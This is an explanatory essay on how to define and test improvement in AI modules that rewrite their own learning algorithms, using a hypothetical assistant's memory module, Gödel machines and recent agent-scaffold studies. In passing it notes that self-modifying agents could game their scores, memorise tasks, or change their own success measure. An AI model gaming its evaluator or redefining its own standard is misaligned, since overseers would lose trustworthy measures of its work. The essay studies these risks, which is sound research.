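# Defining improvement for AI modules that rewrite their own learning algorithms

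## What is a module that rewrites its own learning algorithm?

A self-modifying learning module is a part of an AI system that can change the procedure it uses to learn, as well as what it has learned. Most learning programs cannot do this. A spam filter, for example, updates its estimates each time a user marks a message as junk, but it always uses the same update formula, which programmers wrote. A filter that could also rewrite that formula, and go on using the new version, would be a self-modifying learner.

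The idea goes back at least to *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987), the thesis in which Jürgen Schmidhuber argued that no small set of algorithms captures what learning is, and that a learner needs many strategies for different contexts. Designs for such learners followed, but few of them aimed at practical use. According to *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024), this is now changing because large language models have become competent at reading and writing code.

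*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent as a foundation model (a large, general-purpose neural network, such as a language model) joined to a scaffold, the software around it. The scaffold contains prompts, tools, control logic, and a memory with its own policies for retrieval and update. A module is a part of the system with its own inputs, outputs and job, such as memory, planning or perception. The paper also distinguishes an agent's temporary state, such as a half-finished plan that it discards when the task ends, from the configuration that it carries into the next task. Self-modification is a lasting change that a system or module makes to its own code, memory policy or learning rule, though the system may undo the change later. An assistant that adopts a formal tone for one conversation has not modified itself, because it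 doesn't carry the change into the next one.

### An assistant and its memory

An assistant that handles one person's correspondence, travel and appointments over several years might have a memory module and a planner. The memory module decides what to keep, what to forget, and what to return when queried. The planner sends the queries and uses the results to book trains, draft replies and move meetings. It can access only what the memory module returns. A sensible plan can therefore fail because of an outdated address, and a bad memory can go unnoticed for months if the planner doesn't need the missing items. The memory module can also rewrite the rule it uses to decide what to keep, forget and return.

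Researchers have built similar systems. *MemEvolve* (2025), by the OPPO AI Agent Team and the LV-NUS lab, divides an agent's memory into four operations: encode (convert raw experience into a storable form), store, retrieve, and manage (merge, condense and forget). The two groups rebuilt twelve published memory systems on this plan. Seven have no "manage" step, and so no separate procedure for forgetting.

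### Four things that can change

When someone claims that the assistant's memory has changed, the claim could mean any of four things.

| What changes | An example in the assistant |
|---|---|
| Stored contents | A note arrives that the user has moved to Leeds. |
| Policy for storing and retrieving | The module begins to keep travel notes longer than restaurant notes. |
| Learning rule | The module used to lengthen the life of a type of note after every failed query. Now it does so only when the failure spoiled a plan. |
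| Acceptance rule | A new learning rule used to need a month of better results to survive. Now a week is enough. |

A module's learning rule is the procedure that adjusts its policy in response to experience. The acceptance rule is the test the system uses to decide whether to keep a proposed self-modification. A module's successor is the version that exists after a self-modification.

The items at the top of the table can change a great deal while those further down stay the same. *MetaEvo* (2026) describes a memory in which an evaluator compares each new principle with the stored ones. A paraphrase replaces the older version, and a principle that neither repeats nor contradicts a stored one is added as a new entry. Every principle in such a memory could be replaced while the rules for replacing and adding stayed as the designers wrote them.

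Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, draws similar lines for humans and machines alike, between rules, the mechanisms that change rules, and the criteria that judge the changes. One of his illustrations is the Rescorla–Wagner model of animal conditioning, in which the strength $V$ of an association (between a bell and food, say) changes after each trial by

$$\Delta V = \alpha\beta(\lambda - V)$$

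where $\lambda$ is the strongest association that the food can support and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the speed. Koch treats $V$ as the rule and the equation as the mechanism. A dog whose $V$ rises has learned something about bells. If the equation itself changed, the dog would from then on learn differently about everything the equation governs. On Koch's account a mere change of state is not yet a modification of the system's organisation, so the note about Leeds would not count.

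Koch proposes a transfer test to tell a new policy from a new learning rule. A new policy changes what the system has learned but leaves how it learns roughly the same, whereas a new learning rule changes the course of learning across several fresh tasks. Suppose the assistant gets a new user with quite different habits. If the memory module had only found a good policy for the old user, it should adapt to the new one at its old pace. If it had found a better learning rule, the pace should differ. Koch reports no experiments with this test. He also knows of no uncontroversial case of an artificial system that revises its own criterion, so the bottom row of the table is the most speculative.

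### What the acceptance rule tests

An acceptance rule must use a number, and there are several to choose from. Utility represents how well the whole system is meeting the goals that people gave it. Reward is the signal the system actually receives while it runs. For the assistant, this might be the user's rating of each finished task. Utility and reward can differ, for example when a user gives a bad itinerary full marks because they are too polite to complain.

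Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, write $R(t)$ for all the reward that a learner has collected up to time $t$. If its life ends at time $T$, its goal at time $t$ is to make

$$\frac{R(T)-R(t)}{T-t}$$

the average reward per unit of time from now on, larger than its current average. Time spent on learning counts in the denominator. A memory module that paused for a day to redesign itself would have to earn that day back.

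A local measure, by contrast, scores one module alone, such as by the share of queries for which memory returns the right item. It is usually easier to collect than a score for the whole system, and it isolates the module's performance, but it may not rise and fall with utility. *MemEvolve* instead evaluated each memory design by the performance of the agent that used it, measured by task success, the amount of text the model processed, and delay.

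### Where ordinary learning shades into self-modification

The rows of the table are less distinct than they look, partly because many programming languages blur the line between code and data. A running Lisp program is a data structure that it can inspect and edit. A Prolog program is a collection of facts and rules, and it can add a rule to itself about as easily as a fact. An AI program that keeps its goals and some of its methods in such structures could change how it works without changing anything a programmer would call source code.

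Language models make it even harder to separate a module's stored content from its policy and learning rule. Suppose the assistant's memory stores the note "when the user mentions a deadline, save it twice". This note is text in the store, like the note about Leeds. But if the language model that runs the memory module reads the note and follows it from then on, the note is also part of the policy. A note about how to revise such notes would be part of the learning rule.

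The same thing happens inside neural networks. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, treat a network's weights, the numbers that fix how strongly its units affect one another, as its program. Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, show that a network that rewrites its own weights can do nothing that a network with frozen weights and a changing memory cannot. For any network that rewrites all of its own variables, they construct an emulator, a large enough network with frozen weights that holds the first network's variables in its memory. At each step the emulator reads those variables, computes what the first network would have done (including how it would have rewritten itself), and writes the result back. The two networks give the same outputs for every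 sequence of inputs.

This result concerns what the two kinds of network can represent, not which is easier to train. It means that checking whether the weights or the code have changed is not enough to determine whether a learning rule has changed, because the change may be stored in memory, where it looks like ordinary content.

A different difficulty arises when two programs modify each other. If a function *f* calls *g*, and *g* calls *f*, the pair is recursive although neither function calls itself. Similarly, the planner might adjust the memory module to get faster answers, while the memory module adjusts the planner so that its queries are easier to match. After a few rounds, each module has changed the one that modifies it, but an inspector who examined either one alone would find no self-modification.

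Koch's remedy is to require any claim of self-modification to state where the system's boundary lies. If an outside training program adjusts a model, the model has not changed itself, but the two together may count as a self-modifying system. By this standard, the planner and the memory module together are a self-modifying system, but the planner alone is not. Koch warns that widening the boundary changes which system is being described and does not make the original part any more self-modifying. If the boundary were wide enough to include a system's developers, every software company would count as a self-improving AI.

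### Tuning from outside and tuning from within

A module's learning rule can also change through a process the module doesn't control. This process is usually metalearning, or learning to learn. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes metalearning as an inner learning loop inside an outer one, and cautions that the loops sometimes interfere with each other until learning stops, because each is adapting to something that keeps changing.

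*MemEvolve* works this way. In the inner loop, an agent with one memory design starts with an empty store and fills it while working through a batch of tasks. In the outer loop, a procedure ranks the competing designs by their results, keeps the best few, and produces new designs by altering and recombining the four operations. Then the inner loop starts again. Over the rounds, the way the agent learns from experience improves, but the outer-loop procedure stays the same.

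The alternative is to let the tuning procedure change itself. *Reinforcement learning with self-modifying policies* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Schraudolph, 1997) uses "policy" more broadly than the table above does, to mean all of a learner's modifiable components, and defines a learning algorithm as whatever modifies the policy. A learner has a self-modifying policy if its learning algorithm has modifiable components that are also part of the policy.

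Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering built a learner of this kind whose policy is a table of probabilities. The learner uses the table to draw its next instruction at random, such as adding two numbers, multiplying them, copying one, or jumping back to the start. One instruction raises a chosen probability in the table. Since that instruction has probabilities in the table like any other, a sequence of instructions can make future self-modification more likely, less likely, or different in kind. The design does not separate learning from metalearning, or metalearning from the level above it, because all of them are carried out by instructions drawn in the same way.

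### The regress of meta-levels

The reason to have a module rewrite its own learning algorithm, even though an outer loop is simpler to build and understand, is to avoid the limits of a fixed improver. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hyperagents* that a fixed improver limits whatever it improves, since the system can only get better in ways the improver's design allows. Adding a second improver to improve the first moves the limit up a level, and so does every improver added after that. Kirsch and Schmidhuber point out that metalearning spares researchers from designing the learning algorithm but leaves them to design the metalearning algorithm.

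Self-reference is supposed to end the regress by making the improver part of what it improves. There is then no need for a third level to work on the second, because the second already works on itself. (Zhang and colleagues do this with agents whose improvement procedure is ordinary editable code.)

It isn't obvious that a finite system can rewrite all of itself. Kirsch and Schmidhuber point out that a simple network layer with 1,000 units produces 1,000 numbers at each step but has a million weights, so it has to reuse the numbers to set all the weights. If it multiplies every number in one list of 1,000 by every number in another, it gets a million products, one for each weight. In their network, the weight matrix generates the two lists and a rate of change, and the result updates that same matrix. This method can't set each weight independently in a single step.

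Self-reference removes the tower of separate levels, but something outside the system must still supply a starting point and favour good changes over bad ones. Kirsch and Schmidhuber start from random weights and give more computing time to the versions that earn more reward. They concede that it is an open question whether this selection scheme is itself a minimal outer optimiser. Zhang and colleagues write that every implemented system has some fixed boundary, such as its hardware, execution environment or objective. In their main experiments, the agents could not change the evaluator, the task data, the underlying language model, the number of rounds or the method for selecting which agents to build on. These were fixed partly for safety and partly to stop the agents from gaming their scores.

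The fixed layer of a self-modifying system consists of the parts it cannot change, often including the evaluator and the acceptance rule. Koch's analysis suggests that a system could do without a permanent fixed layer but would still need a temporary one. Any definite judgement on a change requires some criterion that stays fixed while the judgement is made, even if that criterion is revised later.

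*Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* argues for shrinking the fixed layer, on the grounds that unfreezing a component can only raise the best performance the system could in principle reach, because the system can always restore the component's old value. The paper makes an exception for learning dynamics that get in the way. This exception is large, because a memory module that cannot detect that a new learning rule is worse gains little from being able to restore the old one. The assistant therefore starts with the reward signal and the acceptance rule in the fixed layer, while the memory module's contents, policy and learning rule can all change.

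## What counts as an improvement to one module of a larger system?

Suppose the assistant's memory module adopts a new rule for storing and retrieving notes. Over 1,000 queries, the old rule found the right note 600 times, and the new rule finds it 700 times. But the new rule returns notes in a format unfamiliar to the planner, which uses only 70% of them, compared with 90% before. If the assistant answers correctly exactly when the planner uses the right note, the old rule gave 540 correct answers and the new one gives 490. Some weeks later, the planner has adapted and uses 85% of the notes, which gives 595 correct answers.

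Two people could agree on all of these numbers and still disagree about whether the new rule is an improvement, because "improvement" has at least five meanings.

| Definition of improvement | Verdict on the new memory rule |
|---|---|
| The same outputs at lower cost | Does not apply, since the outputs differ |
| A higher local measure | Better: 700 notes found against 600 |
| Higher utility, with the other modules fixed | Worse: 490 correct answers against 540 |
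| Higher utility, after the other modules adapt | Better: 595 correct answers against 540 |
| A greater capacity for later improvements | These numbers don't settle it |

The formal definition in the survey by Ren and colleagues doesn't choose among these. They define self-improvement as an update to the agent's configuration, meaning its model and scaffold together. In simplified notation, with $A_t$ for the configuration at step $t$, the update is

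$$A_{t+1} = U(A_1,\dots,A_t;\ s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is a learning signal, such as a list of failures or a proposed edit, that the agent produces by working on tasks in its current configuration. The update rule $U$ uses that signal and the agent's configurations so far to produce the next configuration. The definition requires the change to last and to come from the agent's own activity. It does not require $A_{t+1}$ to score higher than $A_t$, so the assistant would count as self-improving whether it gave 490 correct answers or 595.

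Yampolskiy (2015) would call a change like that modification, the first of three levels he describes in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. Modification leaves a program no better at its job, as when a virus rewrites its code to escape detection. Weak self-improvement tunes a program to its surroundings. Recursive self-improvement also makes the program better at improving itself.

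### The same outputs at lower cost

Yampolskiy treats efficiency as the easy case. A program becomes more efficient if it solves the same problems faster or with less memory. He divides these gains into those that leave a program in the same complexity class (roughly, its time or memory use still grows at the same rate with problem size) and those that move it to a better one. A memory module that reads through every note twice as fast makes the first kind of gain. One that builds an index, so that a search takes hardly any longer with a million notes than with a thousand, makes something closer to the second. Yampolskiy warns that complexity theory leaves out constant factors that can matter in practice, and with only fifty notes the index may well be slower.

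With this definition, nobody has to say what a good output is. If the old and new versions return identical notes, the developers need only compare the resources each one uses, and the planner doesn't have to adapt. But the definition leaves out most of what anyone would want from a better learning rule. It doesn't cover a module that finds notes its predecessor missed, because the outputs have changed. Yampolskiy does allow comparisons of error rates, or of how close two versions come to the best solution, provided that they do the same job. He thinks this kind of analysis works badly for general-purpose software, which may improve in one area and get worse in another.

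### A higher local measure

The local measure in the example is recall, the share of notes found. The new rule's recall is 70%, up from 60% under the old rule, and the developers can measure this without running the planner.

Recall is sometimes a good guide to the whole system's performance. In *What Should an Agent Remember?*, Huang (2026) gave a small language model facts from streams of ten and asked it questions about them, varying how much the memory passed on. When the memory passed on the needed fact for 30.7% of questions, the model answered 23.3% correctly. At 47.3% recall it answered 36.3% correctly, and with all ten facts in view it answered 73.7% correctly. When the model had the needed fact, it answered correctly between 70% and 75% of the time in every condition. The model corresponds to the assistant's planner, and its use rate barely changed, so correct answers rose in proportion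 to recall. However, every fact in the test had the same one-line form, so no change to the memory could confuse the model with an unfamiliar format.

*Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) examined 8,000 runs in which coding agents with one of three memory systems tried to fix bugs in real software. Most of the entries the memories delivered were irrelevant, and the agents left between 51% and 80% of the relevant ones unused, depending on the system. The share of bugs fixed stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the share fixed by agents without memory. A language model judged which entries the agents had used, so those percentages are less certain than the count of fixed bugs. Still, a memory module in such a system could raise its recall substantially without visibly changing the share of bugs fixed.

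*MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that defer too readily to what they remember, found that 61–62% of all errors across three memory systems came after the system had retrieved the relevant memory. The benchmark focuses on misuse of memory, so the share on ordinary tasks may be lower. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes four steps that help locate such failures. A record has to survive in storage, reach the agent's context, enter its reasoning, and improve the result, and recall covers only the first two of these steps.

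Recall also depends on how the parts of the memory module work together. Huang compared a retriever that matches words with a stronger one that compares meanings. When the store kept only the last five of the ten facts, both had a recall of 46.8%, because the store had already discarded the needed fact in every case they missed. On questions about real paragraphs of text, the stronger retriever scored 1.7 points higher with the limited store and 6.0 points higher with an unlimited one. A developer who tested the stronger retriever only with the limited store would conclude that it added little.

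### Higher utility with the other modules fixed

Ren and colleagues recommend replaying the same situations and swapping only the updated module, which answers the question that recall leaves open. In the assistant's case, the new rule gives 490 correct answers and the old rule gives 540. If the planner will never change, that comparison should be enough to reject the new rule.

They also recommend checking the tasks that the system used to get right. The 700 notes that the new rule finds may not include all of the old 600. The rule might find 150 more restaurant notes but lose 50 about passports and visas. A total that counts every correct answer equally wouldn't show the loss that the user cares about most.

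A test that holds the rest of the system fixed can't detect an improvement to one module when another part is limiting the results. In a robot study, *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), full access to memory let the robot choose correctly in all 202 sequences of tasks. Its success rate rose from 39.1% without memory to 74.3%, but no higher, because its movements failed in the remaining cases even though it knew what to do. The memory held curated records, so the result is little evidence about a memory that writes its own notes. A test can also miss an improvement because its tasks are too easy. In *MemAudit* (2026), agents with no memory completed nearly every task, so task success could not distinguish a good memory from a bad one.

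This definition is also biased against new formats. The planner uses 90% of the old notes because it has had years to adapt to them. The new rule would pass on its first day only if the planner used at least 77% of the new notes (540 out of 700). Yampolskiy raises a general version of this worry. A system that must never get worse, even temporarily, may be unable to improve if its present design is a local maximum, meaning it is better than all nearby designs but worse than some distant ones.

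### Higher utility after the other modules adapt

Letting the planner adapt raises the assistant's correct answers per 1,000 queries from 490 to 595, but whether the change counts as an improvement then depends on when we measure. Compared with the old rule, the assistant gets 50 fewer correct answers per 1,000 queries while the planner is stuck at 70%, and 55 more after it adapts. If the planner stayed at 70% for 10,000 queries and then jumped to 85%, the assistant would be 500 correct answers behind and would need about 9,100 more queries to catch up. Anyone who compared the totals before about query 19,100 would find that the change had done harm.

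The comparison with 540 may also understate the old rule's value, because the planner could have kept adapting to that rule as well. If the same effort had raised its use of the old notes from 90% to 95%, the old rule would now give 570 correct answers, and the new rule would add 25 rather than 55. If the planner had learned to use every one of the old notes, the old rule would give 600 correct answers, more than the new rule. So this definition depends on what would have happened to the other modules without the change, which is much harder to observe than a replay.

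A change to one module can still harm others after they adapt to it. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, define a self-defeating improvement as one in which a model gets better by its own measure but a model that depends on it gets worse, even after the dependent model is retrained on the new inputs. They found examples in a system for self-driving cars, where one model estimates depth from a pair of camera images and other models use the estimates to find cars and pedestrians. Training the depth model with a different objective cut its error from 1.28 to 1.21, but when they retrained a car detector on the new depth estimates, its precision score fell from 39.91 to 38.75. The likely reason is that the new depth model was more accurate at short range, which lowered its overall error, but less accurate at long range, where most of the cars were.

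For pedestrians, one detector's score dropped from 34.42 to 27.64 with the new depth model, even though the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where that model was more accurate. The detector had trained on pedestrians at every distance, and noisy data about the distant ones seems to have spoiled what it learned about the near ones. When the researchers trained it only on near pedestrians, it scored 34.20 with the new depth model and 30.53 with the old one. The depth models and the test were the same in both comparisons. Still, 34.20 is no better than the 34.42 that the detector had reached with the old depth model and the old training. A second detector's best score rose from 44.10 with the old depth model to 46.14 with the new one.

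Wu and colleagues trace such failures to a few sources, and each has a counterpart in the assistant. The new notes might leave out something the planner needs, as the new depth estimates did for distant cars. They might contain everything it needs, but in a form it can't learn to read, however long it trains. Or the planner might be able to learn the format but have seen too few examples, which is the only case where more time helps.

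Once the planner has adapted to the new format, restoring the old rule may look as harmful as adopting the new one did at first. Suppose that after its weeks with the new format, the planner would use only 75% of notes in the old one. Restoring the old rule would then give 450 correct answers instead of 595. A test run on the day of either switch, with the planner held fixed, would therefore favour the rule already in place.

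### A greater capacity for later improvements

The memory module might start logging every failed query with its probable cause. The log slows the module slightly and produces no extra correct answers, so under all of the definitions above, it would be a small loss or no change. But it would help the module choose its next change. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (Turchin, 2018) calls an increase in an agent's ability to improve itself meta-improvement, and distinguishes it from ordinary improvement, in which an agent gets better at consistently reaching its goal.

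Current progress is poor evidence of this capacity. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that makes other programs run faster, applied to its own code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more passes the gains would reach zero. These passes make the program more efficient, but none gives it a new way to find improvements. Similarly, he says that a system that buys more memory has only scaled up, whereas one that designs a faster kind of memory may have become better at improving itself.

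This definition doesn't require that anyone ever benefit. Turchin describes an "optimization trap", in which further self-improvement always looks more valuable than useful work, so the system never returns to the work. A module that spent every night refining its failure log would be an example. It's also hard to measure a capacity before the system has used it, though one could estimate it from the performance of an agent's descendants. Over a long enough period, this definition adds nothing to the previous one, because better changes in the future will eventually raise utility. It is useful as a forecast when someone has to decide on a change before those results exist.

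### Two changes at once

All of this assumes that one module changes at a time. Suppose the memory module starts returning only the best-matching note instead of five, which gives the planner less to misread and raises correct answers from 540 to 560. Suppose instead that the memory module stays the same and the planner starts checking each note against a second one and discarding any it can't confirm. This catches some outdated addresses and raises the total from 540 to 565. With both changes in place, the planner rarely has a second note to check against, so it discards good notes and the total drops to 480.

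A simple calculation captures this. Write $S_0$ for the score of the original system, $S_A$ and $S_B$ for the scores with one change, and $S_{AB}$ for the score with both. The interaction is the joint gain minus the two separate gains:

$$I = (S_{AB}-S_0)-(S_A-S_0)-(S_B-S_0)$$

For the assistant that is $-60-20-25=-105$. If the two changes had been independent, $I$ would be zero and the total would have reached 585.

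An acceptance rule that tests each change against the original system will accept both changes and make the assistant worse. A rule that tests each change against the current system will accept whichever comes first and reject the other. This avoids the harm, but the outcome depends on the order of the changes, and the assistant could end up at 560 when it could have reached 565.

*Beneath the Surface* (2026) measured interactions of this sort in agents that had rewritten their own scaffolds. The researchers split a winning agent's changes into two parts and tested the original agent, each part alone, and both together. On a benchmark of banking tasks, two agents produced by the Hyperagents method had interactions of −6.3 and −6.6 points, with error ranges that end a little below zero. A negative interaction doesn't necessarily mean that the changes harm each other, because two changes that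 fix the same mistakes will also produce a smaller gain together than the sum of their separate gains. In two other cases, however, one part alone did slightly better than both together (34.4 against 32.6, and 37.2 against 36.9).

Changes that hurt individually can also help when combined. In one coding case from the same work, the original agent scored 69.9. One change alone lowered the score to 69.1 and the other alone lowered it to 68.0, but the two together raised it to 72.6. *Beyond the Model* (2026) reports that some parts of a coding agent's scaffold, such as a step that compresses its context, lowered the score when added alone, although the full set scored highest. An acceptance rule that evaluates changes one at a time would reject such parts.

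Testing components in combination can reveal how they interact. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five scaffold components and found tentative signs of a three-component interaction that pairwise effects did not explain. But the number of combinations doubles with each added component, so twenty possible changes would give more than a million. A system that changes itself often can test only a few of them. Measuring an interaction also does not determine which module should be held responsible for the lost answers, which is a matter for internal accounting.

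### Improvement over which tasks?

The 1,000 queries in the example came from one user over one period, and with a different set the numbers might reverse. Ren and colleagues build this dependence into their measure of an agent's performance:

$$m_t = \text{average of } \Phi(x,\tau) \text{ over tasks } x \text{ from } D$$

At step $t$, the agent receives a task $x$ drawn from a range of tasks $D$ and produces a record of actions $\tau$, which an evaluator $\Phi$ scores. The average score is undefined unless $D$ is stated. Ren and colleagues ask for a range that excludes the tasks that guided the changes, and for a fixed limit on resources, because otherwise an agent can raise its score by memorising tasks or using more resources.

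Averaging over every possible task doesn't avoid the choice of which tasks to count. Under the no-free-lunch theorems, which Yampolskiy cites as an obstacle to searching through all possible designs for a mind, all search methods do roughly equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally. Suppose, for example, that the memory can keep only one of two notes, and the user will later ask for one of them. One rule keeps the newer note and another keeps the older. If all possible users count equally, half will want each note, so each rule is right half the time. The newer-note rule does better only if the users in question tend to ask about recent things. Real users do have such tendencies, so improvement is possible, but only relative to a particular range of tasks.

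Yampolskiy goes further and claims that no change is strictly an improvement, since each trades a gain in one area for a loss in another. He asks how to compare a program that is better at chess with one that is better at poker. This seems too strong as a universal claim, because a module that returns the same notes in half the time has improved without any loss. It is more plausible as a description of what usually happens to general-purpose systems. In tests of an AI agent for clinical work, *Asclepius* (2026) added three components to a basic system one at a time. Over all ten batches of cases, a self-revising scaffold helped most and a team of subagents helped least. On the batches held out for testing, the subagents helped most, with a score of 3.97, while the scaffold's 3.82 was barely above the basic system's 3.78.

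Even over an agreed range, an average can hide important differences. Turchin compares an AI that solves ten out of ten tasks of difficulty 100 with one that solves nine out of ten tasks of difficulty 110 and fails badly on the last. He treats their average performance as equal (it is 100 against 99 if a failure scores zero), but he would put the first in a self-driving car and the second in a research laboratory. He therefore describes ability as a distribution of the probability of success across all possible tasks, and lists four useful ways to change it. An AI can raise its typical performance on some type of task, fail less often, transfer skill between types of task, or get better at improving itself. A memory module could improve in any one of these ways while getting worse in the others.

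Turchin also points out that small gains take a lot of testing to confirm. One chess programmer estimated that showing a new version of a program is 1% better takes more than 10,000 games against the old version. Turchin's example of such a result is 5,050 wins to 4,950, but even that is weak evidence, because without draws, two equally good programs would give the new version a lead that large about one time in six. Testing becomes harder above human level because people can no longer supply tasks of known difficulty. Turchin suggests that an AI could compete against copies of itself, as AlphaZero did in training, though this works best in games with a clear winner.

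A system that serves particular goals needs to perform only a limited range of tasks. In Turchin's example, an AI whose only goal is to make paper clips loses nothing if it gets worse at writing poetry. The assistant's tasks are whatever its user asks it to do, and these may change when its memory improves. A user who finds that the assistant remembers last month's meetings may start asking about last year's. Better memory could therefore lower the share of correct answers.

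### When the change alters the standard

So far the measure of improvement has stayed the same while the module changed. Yampolskiy reports a formal definition by Matt Mahoney that requires this. Under this definition, one program can improve on another with respect to a goal only if both have that goal, and Mahoney then compares how well their outputs score on it. A successor with a different goal is therefore neither better nor worse than its predecessor.

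The assistant's memory module could raise the problem in a small way. Suppose that when it adopts its new retrieval rule, it also changes its local measure from the share of queries for which it finds the right note to the share of those notes that the planner uses. The new rule scores higher than the old one on the old measure, with 70% against 60%. On the new measure it scores lower, with 70% against 90% at first and 85% against 90% after the planner has adapted. The module would therefore have reason to make the change under its old measure, but to go back under the new measure, which the change itself introduced.

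A single module can be judged by ignoring both local measures and counting the assistant's correct answers. The user and the developers care about those answers, and the module's own measure of success has no special authority. This works only because the module is part of a larger system that has its own standard. Yampolskiy credits Hugo de Garis with the observation that the top-level structures of a self-improving system have no higher module to judge them. The same would be true of a change to the assistant's utility, so anyone who called it an improvement would have to say whether they were judging by the old utility or the new one.

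## Can a system prove that a change is an improvement before making it?

Most of the comparisons so far require someone to run the changed system and count its correct answers. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) instead proposes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved, from axioms stored inside it, that the rewrite will raise its utility. The program is named after Kurt Gödel, the logician who in 1931 constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves.

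If the assistant were a Gödel machine, it would have to prove, from a description of its own code and its user, that a new retrieval rule for its memory module was worth adopting, instead of trying the rule for a month.

### The parts of a Gödel machine

The machine starts with a program that has two parts, which share the computer's time. One part interacts with the world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm, even a poor one. The other searches for proofs.

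The proof searcher works from axioms of several kinds, in addition to the usual ones for logic, arithmetic and probability.

| Axioms about | Example in the assistant |
|---|---|
| Hardware | How each instruction changes the contents of storage |
| Rewards and costs | What a good rating is worth, and what each instruction costs |
| Environment | What the user might ask next, and how likely each request is |
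| Initial state | The exact starting code of the memory module, the planner and the proof searcher |
| Utility | The total reward expected before the assistant is retired |

Schmidhuber argues that a program can store a full description of itself as an axiom without contradiction, because a program can print its own code.

The searcher runs small programs, called proof techniques, that write proofs. A technique can lengthen a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording something the machine has observed in its own storage, so it cannot insert an invalid step. A technique can also write a candidate replacement program, which Schmidhuber calls the switchprog, and make the machine check whether the last line of the proof justifies running it.

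The searcher divides its time among the techniques by giving each technique $w$ a starting probability $P(w)$. In phase $i$ it runs $w$ for up to $2^i P(w)$ steps. A technique with a probability of 1/1,024 gets one step in phase 10, two in phase 11 and 1,024 in phase 20. The step limit prevents a technique that never finishes from blocking the others.

### Switching now or searching on

Schmidhuber's standard formula for utility is the reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

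$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau=\text{time}}^{T} r(\tau)\ \middle|\ s, Env\right]$$

Here $s$ is the machine's present state, $Env$ is the state of its environment, $r(\tau)$ is the reward at time $\tau$, and $T$ is the end of the machine's lifetime. $E_\mu$ is an average over possible futures, weighted by a probability distribution $\mu$. $\mu$ may be unknown, but the machine's axioms restrict it to a set of possible distributions. Other utilities would also work, such as one that counts only the worst case.

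Before a rewrite, the machine must prove what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem. In simplified notation, it is

$$u(\text{run the switchprog at } t_1) > u(\text{continue the current program at } t_1)$$

The time $t_1$ is slightly in the future because checking the proof takes time. If $t_1$ has not passed when the check ends, the machine waits until then and hands control to the switchprog.

The right-hand side is the value of continuing to search, which may lead to a better rewrite later. Suppose the assistant has 100 days left, answers 1,000 queries a day, and earns one unit of reward per correct answer. It now gets 540 right each day. The searcher has found a memory rule that would raise this to 560, and if it continued, it would find one on day 20 that gives 600. Continuing is worth 20 days at 540 plus 80 days at 600, or 58,800. A switchprog that installs the 560 rule and deletes the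 proof searcher is worth only 56,000, so the machine should not run it. A switchprog that installs the same rule but keeps the searcher is worth 59,200, because the assistant gets 560 right each day until the better rule is found. With only ten days left, even the switchprog that deletes the searcher would be worth more than continuing, 5,600 compared with 5,400.

The proof only needs to establish which of these totals is larger, not what they are. Schmidhuber gives the example of a rewrite that doubles the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines. If making the rewrite takes a negligible part of the machine's life, it may be easy to prove the rewrite worthwhile without knowing what the searcher will find. In another example, an agent has an empty fridge at 8 p.m. and the shops close at 8.30. It can justify leaving immediately without first working out the best route.

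### In what sense an accepted rewrite is optimal

Schmidhuber proves that any rewrite accepted in this way is globally optimal, meaning that running the switchprog has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find another. Continuing the current program already includes every alternative that the searcher might find later. If waiting for one of them had higher utility, the target theorem would be false, and the machine could not prove it from correct axioms.

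Because utility covers the rest of the machine's life, the machine can accept a temporary loss. On the first day, a Gödel machine with a long enough life could adopt the memory rule with the unfamiliar note format if it could prove that the planner would adapt.

The same sum includes a rewrite's effects on later rewrites. If a switchprog replaced the proof searcher with an unreliable one, the bad changes that followed would reduce utility. For this reason, Schmidhuber says, one proof covers every level of metalearning. The machine can even replace its utility function, but only if the replacement is better according to the old function.

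Still, "globally optimal" here means only that the accepted rewrite beats whatever this searcher would have gone on to find. The comparison excludes even a much better memory rule if the searcher would not reach it within the machine's life. The theorem also does not guarantee that the machine will ever accept a rewrite.

The theorem also assumes that someone can write the utility as a formula and that the axioms are consistent. A machine with inconsistent axioms could prove that any rewrite was the best one. Even with consistent axioms, a rewrite the machine proves best can be bad in practice. For example, the axiom "the user never travels" doesn't contradict arithmetic, but a machine with that axiom might prove that it should delete the user's passport number.

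### Improvements that have no proof

Many useful changes may have no proof. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Rice showed that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given non-trivial property. Schmidhuber replies that Rice's theorem concerns infinite domains, whereas a machine with a limited life encounters a limited number of events. The machine ignores any change it can't prove useful, and he argues that humans could not do much better in such cases.

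Developers often adopt changes they can't prove useful because the changes did well in tests, and some of these turn out to be improvements. A Gödel machine can use test results too, by recording its observations as theorems and combining them with its axioms about probability. After 1,000 trial queries, it might prove that a new memory rule has the higher expected reward given those results. Such a proof would be closer to a statistical calculation than to a guarantee, and it would depend on the assumptions about users in the machine's axioms before the trial.

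Those assumptions can range from strong axioms that describe a completely predictable environment to weak ones that allow any environment that follows computable probabilities. Strong assumptions tend to permit shorter proofs, but they are more likely to be false.

The assistant's planner is part of the machine, so the axioms can describe its code exactly. In principle, the machine could prove in advance that the planner would at first leave many of the new notes unused. But if the planner were a language model with billions of weights, there might be no short proof of how it would read a note, even if the axioms listed every weight exactly. Proving anything about the user would be harder still, because nobody has an exact description of the user to turn into axioms.

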